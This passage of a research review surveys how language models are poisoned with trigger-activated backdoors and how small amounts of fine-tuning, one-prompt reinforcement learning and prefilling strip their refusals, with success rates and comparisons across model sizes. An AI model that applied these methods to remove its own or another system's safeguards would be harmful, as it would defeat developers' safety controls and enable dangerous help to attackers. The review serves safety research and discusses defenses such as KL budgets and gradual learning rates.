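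At every size tested, 250 documents were enough to poison the model and 100 were not. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. If the attack had required the same share of the data at both sizes, an attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model. Needing only a constant number makes the attack much easier, and easier still as training sets grow and take in more of the web.

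Whether this is strong evidence that larger models learn harmful behavior more efficiently depends on what the additional clean text does. If clean text dilutes the poison, the larger models learned the behavior despite about 22 times as much dilution, so they must have learned more from each poisoned document. If clean text has no effect, size gave no advantage, because every model needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

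The evidence is closer to the second case. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attacks worked about equally well. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by three made-up Latin words. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Souly and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of Bowen and colleagues, but only if additional clean data weakens the poison at least slightly. Their experiment can't rule out a modest advantage for larger models, since the number of documents needed could be anywhere from 100 to 250 at each size.

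Producing gibberish is also far simpler than giving competent help with a crime. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training didn't survive later fine-tuning. The Llama experiment did involve harmful requests, but it used only one model size, so it provides no evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable.

The number of training steps that include poisoned data may matter more than the number of poisoned examples. In experiments on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the attack needed more poisoned examples when each poisoned batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each step contains. If so, the effect of a limit on harmful examples would depend on how the trainer batches them.

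Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random corruption damages a model's predictions of clean text. The relative damage Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

with ε the corrupted share of the data. Both C and a were higher in larger models. A higher C means more damage at any given share, while a higher a means that the damage shrinks faster as corruption becomes rare. Larger models could therefore be more sensitive to heavy corruption and less sensitive to traces of it. This concerns general quality and not harmful behavior, but it is another reason to doubt that one rule about size holds at every dose.

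### Slipping back toward pre-training

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose elasticity as a reason why safety training in particular might be easy to undo. Elasticity is their term for a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to the behavior it learned in pre-training, as a stretched spring returns to its resting length.

They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. Better prediction therefore means shorter files, and training a model to lower its loss is the same as training it to compress its data. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so when it has to compress several datasets together, it does best by prioritizing the largest.

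Now let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the much smaller set of alignment data and D₃ a still smaller set of new fine-tuning data. Ji and colleagues prove that as D₃ grows, compression gets worse on both of the older datasets, at rates related by

(rate for D₂) ≈ k · (rate for D₁), with k = |D₁| / |D₂|

up to a constant factor. If the pre-training data is ten thousand times larger than the alignment data, the model loses its fit to the alignment data on the order of ten thousand times faster. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weak one much further.

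The proof applies to a simplified model of training. It assumes that the frequencies of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common texts and a long tail of rare ones. It also treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, and nothing in it directly rewards the model for still fitting its pre-training data. The factor k depends on the amounts of data, not the number of parameters, so the theorem implies that larger models are more elastic only to the extent that developers train them on more text.

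Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first was that moving a model back toward its original behavior should be easier than moving it further away. They fine-tuned Llama models in stages and saved a copy after each stage. They then trained earlier copies on the replies of later ones (forward) and later copies on the replies of earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by less than 0.001. It might have been lower only because the earlier copies wrote more predictable replies, which are easier for any model to imitate.

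The second prediction was that models with more safety training should lose their safe behavior faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe replies started out safest, but their safety dropped fastest and they ended up less safe than the others. The decline was steep at first and then leveled off. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to write positive movie reviews and then negative ones. The movie review training involved no refusals, so the effect isn't specific to safety training.

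In one experiment with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, larger models declined faster at first and more slowly later. A second experiment compared copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. More pre-training had a similar effect. The TinyLlama result is more informative because the number of parameters stayed the same. It suggests that some of the apparent effect of size could come from the larger amounts of text that developers use to train larger models.

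Three sizes from one family can't establish a general law, and Ji and colleagues leave measuring the strength of the trend to future work. A faster decline would also occur if larger Qwen models simply learned faster from the unsafe examples. To show that elasticity grows with size, an experiment would have to find that greater size speeds up a model's return to its pre-training behavior more than it speeds up learning new behavior.

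### Faster learning or weaker refusals

Bowen and colleagues consider two possible explanations for their results. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything, harmful or not, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. They suggest testing whether the trend with size is steeper for harmful behavior than for harmless behavior. The two slopes should match if larger models just learn faster, but the slope for harmful behavior should be steeper if their safety training is easier to remove.

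No one appears to have published that comparison across a range of model sizes. Bowen and colleagues' data comes close, since giving harmful answers requires overcoming refusals, while writing biased commentary probably depends less on doing so. The slope was steeper for harmful answers (0.063) than for biased commentary (0.040). But the difference of 0.023 is smaller than its standard error (about 0.026 if the two estimates are independent), and the two scores use different scales.

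Several other results support the explanation that larger models learn faster. The Tk-Instruct models in the James Bond experiment didn't refuse requests to begin with, yet the larger ones still learned the poisoned behavior in fewer passes. Bowen and colleagues also describe work by Halawi and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to read a cipher and then to answer harmful requests written in it. GPT-4 learned to do this, but GPT-3.5 failed to learn the cipher. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models learned biased answers faster, but that models of all sizes learned toxic ones at a similar speed. The paper suggests this is because bias is subtler and takes more understanding to learn. If larger models had weaker safety training in general, they should have learned toxic answers faster too.

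In reinforcement learning, safety training can even protect larger models better than smaller ones. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used an environment where models could learn harmful exploits. Larger chat models learned few or none. Chat models with 7 billion parameters learned hardly any, but two base models of that size, trained the same way, learned about as many as the smallest chat models. The protection therefore came from safety training, not size. The larger chat models rarely tried anything harmful, so reinforcement learning had little harmful behavior to strengthen. Supervised fine-tuning on harmful replies removes this protection because the data supplies the harmful behavior. When the fine-tuning data is harmless, though, larger models sometimes lose less of their safety than smaller ones.

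Bowen and colleagues cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which safety training was worse at removing backdoors from larger models. This result fits neither explanation well. It is only weak evidence against the idea that larger models learn everything faster. If they did, one might expect them to learn faster from safety training too, but safety training that never includes the trigger puts little pressure on a model to change what it does when the trigger appears.

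On balance, faster learning explains more of these results than weaker refusals do, although better writing could account for part of the trend in harmful answers. A cleaner test would teach models of several sizes to refuse a harmless kind of request, such as cooking questions, then measure how many examples it takes to undo the refusals. The same models would also learn an equally unfamiliar harmless skill. If larger models had the same advantage on both tasks, improving their refusals would do little to slow harmful fine-tuning, and developers would have to let through fewer and fewer harmful examples as models grow. If larger models had a greater advantage in unlearning the refusals, the problem would be how refusals are trained, which developers can change.

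## Experiments and case reports in which a little fine-tuning removed refusals

Most published attempts to remove a model's refusals have needed very little fine-tuning. Researchers did it with ten examples in 2023 and with a single prompt in 2026. Ten examples and one prompt aren't comparable amounts of training, so these results don't show that the amount needed has fallen tenfold. Neither figure measures how much the fine-tuning changed the model.

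### Ten harmful examples

In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with replies that fulfilled them. They then tested the models on the 330 HEx-PHI requests, none of which had appeared in training. The table shows the share of these requests that each model fulfilled.

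| Model | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They trained Llama themselves, which took five gradient steps with batches of ten. They contrast this with the thousands or millions of examples used in safety training. They didn't try fewer than ten examples, so fewer might be enough to remove refusals.

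Fine-tuning on ten examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals far more than Llama's. This may be because more capable models learn from fewer examples. The learning rate or training method could also have been different, because OpenAI controlled the fine-tuning and let customers choose only the number of passes through the data.

The number of passes can matter as much as the number of examples. Qi and colleagues wrote another ten examples, intended to make the models more obedient, that contained no harmful requests. After three passes through these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 7.3% of the test requests. This rose to 49.1% after five passes and 87.3% after ten. A limit of ten examples would have allowed all three runs. Llama was more fragile at first on this data, fulfilling 54.2% of the test requests after three passes.

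The rest of the training data also matters. When the researchers mixed 100 examples of safe behavior with the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 23.0% of the test requests instead of 91.8%. The lower rate was still more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication, so the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures describe the service as it was in 2023. Newer open models have similar weaknesses. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a small amount of harmful LoRA training raised the attack success rate of Google's Gemma-2-2B above 70% on three sets of requests. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost its refusals just as badly.

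### Harmless data

Customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models for one pass through datasets of thousands of everyday instructions and answers. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 4.5% to 23.9% and Llama's from 0.6% to 12.1%. The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt for each dataset.

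These losses are smaller than those from ten harmful examples, despite much larger training sets. With Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened Llama's safety more. Additional passes over the data didn't always weaken it further, perhaps because an overfitted model also gives poorer answers to harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget their safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful works against its refusals.

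Later work found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals nearly as much as fine-tuning on harmful data. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on 50 safe replies, many of which were explicit refusals. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fulfilled almost none of their 283 requests about biological weapons. Afterward it fulfilled 74%, about the same as after training on 51 harmful examples. The harmless run used twice the learning rate of the harmful one, which may be why the results were so close. With equal learning rates, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model went from fulfilling 3% of the requests to 60% after training on the harmless examples and 80% after training on the harmful ones.

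*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which also scored the quality of the replies, found a wider gap. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 out of 1 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberate attacks. Harmful data is usually worse, but a customer can't count on harmless data to leave refusals intact. A budget that counts only harmful examples would not limit the damage from harmless ones.

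### One prompt

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to remove refusals from 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The models included versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Ministral, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The researchers trained each model on one prompt, a fairly mild request for misinformation. The model wrote its own replies in groups of eight, with no supplied replies to copy, and another AI model scored them, giving the highest scores to those that fulfilled the request harmfully and in detail.

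The table shows the average results for all 15 models on several of the tests.

| Test | Before | After training on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests fulfilled) | 12% | 89% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests, scored for willingness and quality) | 14% | 59% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66% | 68% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 78% | 74% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62% | 54% |

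The StrongREJECT figure is probably the better guide to how much useful help the models gave, because models that barely work can get high scores from the AdvBench judge. For example, a version of Ministral 3 14B that others had modified in a different way solved only 1.7% of the grade-school math problems, yet it scored about 90% on AdvBench and less than 1% on StrongREJECT. The models trained on one prompt still worked, but a high AdvBench score may exaggerate how much dangerous help they gave.

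On average, the models kept most of their usefulness, as Russinovich and colleagues say, but some lost a lot. Qwen3-14B's math score fell from 92.1% to 70.6%, and a DeepSeek model based on Llama fell from 58.6% to 25.0% on following instructions.

To compare methods, the researchers multiplied each model's attack success rate by the share of its usefulness that it kept. Training on one prompt averaged 79%, and training on a larger set averaged 81%. Abliteration, which involves no training and instead removes a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, averaged 69%.

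The loss of refusals extended far beyond misinformation. On Sorry-Bench, a set of requests in 44 categories, GPT-OSS-20B fulfilled 13% of requests before fine-tuning and 93% after. The fine-tuned model fulfilled at least 60% in every category, including violent crime, terrorism and malware. Each category has only about ten requests, so the category figures are rough, but the overall change is clear. The same model scored only 46% on StrongREJECT, so it gave weak help with many of the requests it no longer refused.

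Such a wide effect from one prompt suggests that refusals in different categories depend on something they share. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after training. Its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93% of the requests got a lower rating. The training may have changed how the model judged requests as well as how it replied.

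When the researchers tried a similar method on an image generator, training on sexual images had a smaller and less consistent effect on violent ones. They suggest that language models acquire a broad range of harmful abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning removes a refusal habit that covers all of them. An image generator may never have learned to make some kinds of harmful images.

### One prompt is not one training signal

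Training on one prompt can still give the model many scored replies to learn from. Each group contained eight replies, and the researchers copied the prompt across several processors, which multiplied the number of replies. Runs usually lasted between one and ten passes. The model's replies changed somewhat after each update, so the scores kept providing new information, whereas the supervised experiments used the same fixed replies on every pass.

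Russinovich and colleagues' figure of one prompt, like Morris and colleagues' 13 trained parameters, counts only the thing that was scarce. To compare the one-prompt runs with the ten-example runs, we would also need to know how many replies the judge scored, how many gradient steps the trainer took and how far the model's output moved. Russinovich and colleagues' result shows that a cap on distinct prompts gives little protection, but it doesn't show that a single gradient step or a single scored reply would do the same damage.

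### Why the KL penalty didn't protect the refusals

The training also included a KL penalty toward the original aligned model, but the refusals disappeared anyway.

A penalty on divergence still lets training move the model as far as the reward justifies. Suppose that a judge gives a refusal 0 and a harmful reply 1, and that the aligned model complies 1% of the time. Under the exp(r/β) rule that Lambert derived for ideal training, a penalty strength β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of complying by about 22,000, so the model complies more than 99% of the time. Its divergence is then about 4.6 nats, so the penalty is 0.46, while the reward rises by almost 1.

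If β is 1, the same calculation gives a compliance rate of about 3%. A hard cap of 1.6 nats would limit compliance to about half, however large the reward. These figures are only a rough guide to the Microsoft experiment, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group of replies, but they show how much a penalty's effect depends on its strength.

Russinovich and colleagues used a small β and adjusted it for each model family to protect the model's general abilities while they tried to remove its refusals. They don't report how many nats of divergence the training produced, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a small KL budget would have preserved the refusals.

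The penalty also covered only the training prompts. In the one-prompt runs, it measured how much the model's replies to the misinformation request changed, but not its replies to questions about malware or terrorism. A hard cap would have the same weakness if the trainer measured divergence only on the training prompts. A developer who wants to protect refusals with a KL budget therefore needs to measure divergence on harmful requests too, including kinds that don't appear in the training data.

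Microsoft notes in its summary of the experiment that safety training still reduces harmful output in many real deployments. Training the model further can weaken this protection, so the company recommends repeating safety tests alongside the usual tests of ability whenever someone does so.

### Larger released models

The 15 models in the Microsoft experiment were fairly small. Evidence on larger models comes mostly from individual cases, in which a team chose one or a few models, removed the refusals and reported the result.

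In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 fine-tuning the model on a single GPU with a memory-saving form of LoRA. Its refusal rate fell to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests, and it kept its scores on two tests of general ability. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), researchers trained GPT-4 on 340 examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and got harmful replies up to 95% of the time. The fine-tuned model nearly matched the original on standard tests and beat it on some.

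In April 2026, Yong and colleagues reportedly used similar fine-tuning on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and cut its refusals on one set of harmful requests from 100% to 5% for under $500. If those figures are right, removing refusals from a recent large model costs about as much as it did in 2023. However, the attacker's cost depends as much on computing prices as on the amount of training, so it doesn't measure how much the model changed.

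In a more controlled comparison, Hossain and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 64 harmful examples with LoRA and scored the replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version. As in the poisoning experiments, the larger models may have scored higher partly because they write better.

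The figure of 64 examples understates the work involved. Hossain and colleagues tried 30 combinations of training settings on each of the larger models. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Someone who has downloaded a model could realistically do the same search, since they can try as often as they like. A customer who gets one attempt with fixed settings would probably do less damage.

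Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack on smaller models, with at most 64 gradient steps and only 2% harmful training examples. Even after a search for the best settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.39 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.56, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 after the stronger attack. The limits reduced the damage, but a good deal remained. Because the researchers applied both limits together, it is unclear which one helped more.

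Other modified models are already in public use. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, Adam Hadley reported tests of 27 models on requests related to terrorism. Outsiders had deliberately removed the safety training from two of them, and those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Hadley also cites the removal of refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. That case involved editing the weights directly, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning a model that large would need.

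One successful case proves that a model's refusals don't always survive a particular amount of training, and it puts an upper limit on the amount needed to remove them. It doesn't establish the minimum, because the team may have used more training than necessary. It also doesn't show how often an attack would succeed with different data or settings. Researchers are more likely to publish an attack that worked than one that failed, so published successes don't show how many models resisted.

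Comparing separate cases is an even less reliable way to find the effect of size. The Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-4 and Kimi experiments differed in their training data, methods and test requests, and the companies that made the models had used different methods to train them to refuse. Measuring the effect of size requires a uniform experiment like the one by Bowen and colleagues. The case reports show that large models are vulnerable, but not whether they are more vulnerable than small ones.

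### What removing refusals exposes

A model's abilities limit how dangerous it is without refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI tried to measure this danger with what they call the safety gap. They multiplied the share of dangerous requests a model fulfilled by its accuracy on related multiple-choice questions. The safety gap is how much this product rises when someone removes the model's refusals.

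The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on 51 harmful examples. The table shows their results for biology. The gap is calculated from the rounded figures in their paper, and accuracy was measured after fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy | Requests fulfilled before | Requests fulfilled after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
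| Llama, 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 45% | 74% | 51% | −0.15 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.03 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.41 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 82% | 20% | 95% | 0.62 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.60 |

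Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. This is broadly right, but the gap widened for different reasons in the two model families. Almost all the Llama models refused most requests before fine-tuning, and the larger ones had more knowledge for fine-tuning to expose. However, the gap was smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion-parameter one, because the larger model already fulfilled 18% of the requests before fine-tuning.

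In the Qwen family, much of the widening in the safety gap came from better refusals in the larger models. The two smallest models fulfilled about three-quarters of the requests before any tampering, so there was little protection to remove. Fine-tuning made the smallest one less compliant and less accurate. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how well a model refused before tampering, and a narrow gap can mean that its refusals never worked.

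Among the models with at least 7 billion parameters, these results show little sign that size made refusals easier to remove. Compliance after fine-tuning was 98% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 92% for the 72-billion-parameter one, while accuracy rose with size from 75% to 84%. Between the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 405-billion-parameter one, compliance rose from 73% to 80% and accuracy from 73% to 85%. The larger models didn't take fewer gradient steps either. The smaller Llama took 8 and the larger one took 20, though the researchers used a lower learning rate for the larger model and didn't look for the smallest number of steps that would work.

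Larger models also kept more of their general usefulness. On harmless trivia questions, fine-tuning reduced answer quality from 93% to 70% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only from 97% to 92% for the 405-billion-parameter model. An attacker who fine-tunes a small model may therefore make it noticeably less useful.

The safety gap is still an indirect measure of danger. The multiple-choice questions are harmless, and random guessing would get about a quarter of them right. The researchers acknowledge that their method could overestimate a model's abilities, because the model might do worse on real dangerous requests than on these questions. Choosing the right answer from four is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work.

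OpenAI ran a more demanding test before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, first used reinforcement learning to cut the model's refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology and cybersecurity to simulate an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. For biology, they assumed the attacker would also have web browsing and specialized training data.

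Part of the resulting improvement in biology came from the loss of refusals. On one test of written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to reply, while the modified model did better than human experts. But the modified model remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. Overall, it was less capable than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model was also below that threshold.

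Hadley wrote in July 2026 that he knew of no major open release whose developer had published an attempt to remove its own model's refusals. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b is a counterexample, although it didn't test small fine-tuning budgets. The test suggests that exposing abilities a model already has can take much less training than adding new ones. If so, the harm someone can do with a small fine-tuning budget depends heavily on the base model. Next year's model will probably know more than this year's, even though fifty harmful examples might remove refusals about as completely from both.

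## Measurements of which output tokens safety training changes

Qi and colleagues (2024, published at ICLR 2025) compared aligned and base models one output token at a time. They argued that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples may be enough to remove a model's refusals because safety training changed so little. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) defines their idea of shallow safety alignment by two conditions: the aligned model behaves well over the first few tokens, and its KL divergence from the base model is small at later positions.

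A model can meet both conditions and still pass ordinary safety tests. Suppose a base model begins a harmful reply 70% of the time, and training cuts this to 0.1% by changing only the probabilities of the first token. Harmful replies become 700 times rarer, and the KL divergence from the base model is only about 1.2 nats. But if a reply does start harmfully, the model continues it exactly as the base model would.

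### Base models that start with a refusal

Aligned models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. On the 330 HEx-PHI requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues tested how much these phrases matter by forcing base models to begin their replies with them. The table shows the share of requests that each base model then fulfilled.

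| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When its replies were started with the longest refusal phrase, the Gemma base model fulfilled slightly fewer of the requests than its aligned counterpart, which fulfilled 2.1% without a supplied opening. Base models learn from ordinary writing that text opening with a refusal rarely goes on to provide what it refused. Safety training can therefore take the shortcut of making refusal phrases likely and relying on what the base model already learned for the rest of the reply.

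This experiment shows that the shortcut would work, but not that real safety training uses it. It may also make the base models look a little safer than they were, since a rambling or half-useful answer would not have received the top harmfulness score.

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests even before chat training. When the prompt is written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, the base versions of LLaMA 1 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B refuse about half of harmful requests on average, compared with about 90% for the corresponding chat models. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 may have learned this from ChatGPT's refusals on the web or from training text that other models wrote. LLaMA 1's training text predates ChatGPT, and its refusals are blunter, often just a statement that it doesn't know how to help. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the same pattern of internal activity controls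 refusals before and after chat training, so this training seems to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse.

Strengthening a behavior that the base model already shows takes little divergence from that model. If it already refuses a request half the time, training it to always refuse takes only about 0.7 nats.

### Where the KL divergence lies

To see whether aligned models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues needed harmful replies to all 330 requests. They got them from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose refusals they had removed by fine-tuning. They then gave the aligned and base models the same request x and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful reply y, and compared their predictions for token k:

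D( π_aligned(· | x, y₁ … y_{k−1}) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … y_{k−1}) )

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the KL divergence was much higher at the first few token positions than at later ones. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training changes the models' output distributions mostly at the first few tokens.

That conclusion goes slightly further than the measurement supports. A KL budget counts divergence along replies that the model itself writes. An aligned model answers harmful requests with refusals, but Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful replies, which it almost never writes. The two calculations are sure to agree only at the first token, before either model has seen any of the reply. At later positions, the experiment measures how much safety training changed the model's behavior once a reply has turned harmful. That change seems to be small, which is the more important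 finding for safety.

Differences that peak at the start of a reply aren't specific to safety training. Qi and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who compared aligned and base models outside safety and also found that the differences fade as a reply gets longer. Qi and colleagues also point out that KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change made the model safer or more dangerous.

Some of the divergence has little to do with harm. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) used related measures to compare aligned and base models token by token and found a similar decline along the reply. The tokens that the base model still favored were mostly formatting and punctuation. *EOPSA* (2026) classified the tokens on which a model in safety training differed most from the model it was learning to imitate. Tokens that mattered for safety, such as those naming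 a risk or turning toward a refusal, made up 29.0% of these tokens and accounted for 48.3% of the KL divergence. The rest of the divergence came from function words and other stylistic tokens. If other safety training is similar, a cap on total KL divergence limits a good deal of stylistic change as well as the changes that matter for safety.

### Supplying the opening of a harmful reply

If safety training has changed later tokens little, a model that has begun a harmful reply should often finish it. Anyone who runs an open model can test this by prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the reply and letting the model continue. Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the first tokens of the harmful replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

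Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, as expected if safety training mainly protects those tokens. But the rate of harmful replies leveled off below 60%, even with 40 tokens of harmful text supplied. The model may have gone back to refusing in some cases and written a poor answer in others. For comparison, the base model fulfilled 68.6% of the same requests with no supplied opening.

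Other attacks probably exploit the same weakness without writing the opening directly. One uses a search program to find a string of odd-looking text that, when added to the request, makes the model likely to begin with "Sure, here is". It succeeded on 36.5% of HEx-PHI requests, averaged over the best three of ten attempts. Another samples replies under many different settings and keeps the most harmful one, and it succeeded on 54.9%. Even a model that fails to begin with a refusal only 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in 50 tries.

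The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and have only seven billion parameters. Qi and colleagues also judged safety only by whether the models fulfilled harmful requests, so their results don't show whether honesty training, for instance, is equally shallow.

Later models have the same weakness to prefilling. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied much longer harmful openings to models from six open families and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On the AdvBench requests, 25 tokens cut the refusal rates of the open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens.

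These figures aren't directly comparable with Qi and colleagues' success rates. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for standard refusal phrases, so they would have missed a refusal that came later or used unusual wording. A model that doesn't refuse may also write something useless. Still, the scoring alone can't easily explain drops this large.

### The first few gradient steps

Fine-tuning on harmful examples also has most of its early effect on the first few tokens of the answer. Qi and colleagues measured the loss and gradients at each token position as they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests and answers. At the start, the loss was much higher on the first few tokens than on later ones, because the aligned model gave harmful openings very low probability. The gradients were largest there too, so those predictions changed fastest.

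The researchers also measured the fine-tuned model's divergence from the aligned model at each token of replies that the fine-tuned model wrote itself. Averaged over such replies, the per-token divergences add up to the total KL divergence, and most of it was again in the first few tokens.

The table shows how quickly the attack success rate rose. The last column gives a lower bound on the average KL divergence on harmful requests, calculated from that rise by classifying each reply only as harmful or not. The real divergence was probably higher, since the wording of the replies changed too.

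| Gradient steps | Attack success rate | Minimum divergence from the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 0.4 nats |
| 4 | 76.4% | 2.7 nats |
| 6 | 87.9% | 3.3 nats |

Training for 25 passes through the data gave a success rate of 88.9%, so the first six steps caused nearly all of the increase. The third and fourth steps together added more than twice as much to the success rate as the first two, so raising a cap from two steps to four would have allowed a mostly harmful model. A cap of 1.6 nats, measured on harmful requests, would have stopped the training by the fourth step.

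Capping the number of steps protects even less against accidental damage. In an appendix, Qi and colleagues describe fine-tuning the same model on two harmless tasks, writing database queries and summarizing chats, for more than 600 steps each. Training on queries raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% by the end. With summaries, the rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% by the end. Stopping at ten steps would have prevented only about a tenth of the increase.

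Qi and colleagues suspect that the first tokens explain the effect here too. Aligned models learn to begin helpful replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but replies in the task data start directly with the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients on the opening tokens, which may disrupt the model's refusal phrases as well as its friendly ones.

The size of the early steps mattered more than the total number of steps. When the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, the attack success rate after the full run was 3.8% instead of 23.4% for chat summaries, and 3.3% instead of 15.4% for database queries. The model learned both tasks just as well. With the 100 harmful examples, the gradual increase made no difference, and the attack success rate still reached 89.4%. Small early steps can protect refusals from the side effects of training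 on harmless tasks, but not from data that consistently trains the model to give harmful replies.

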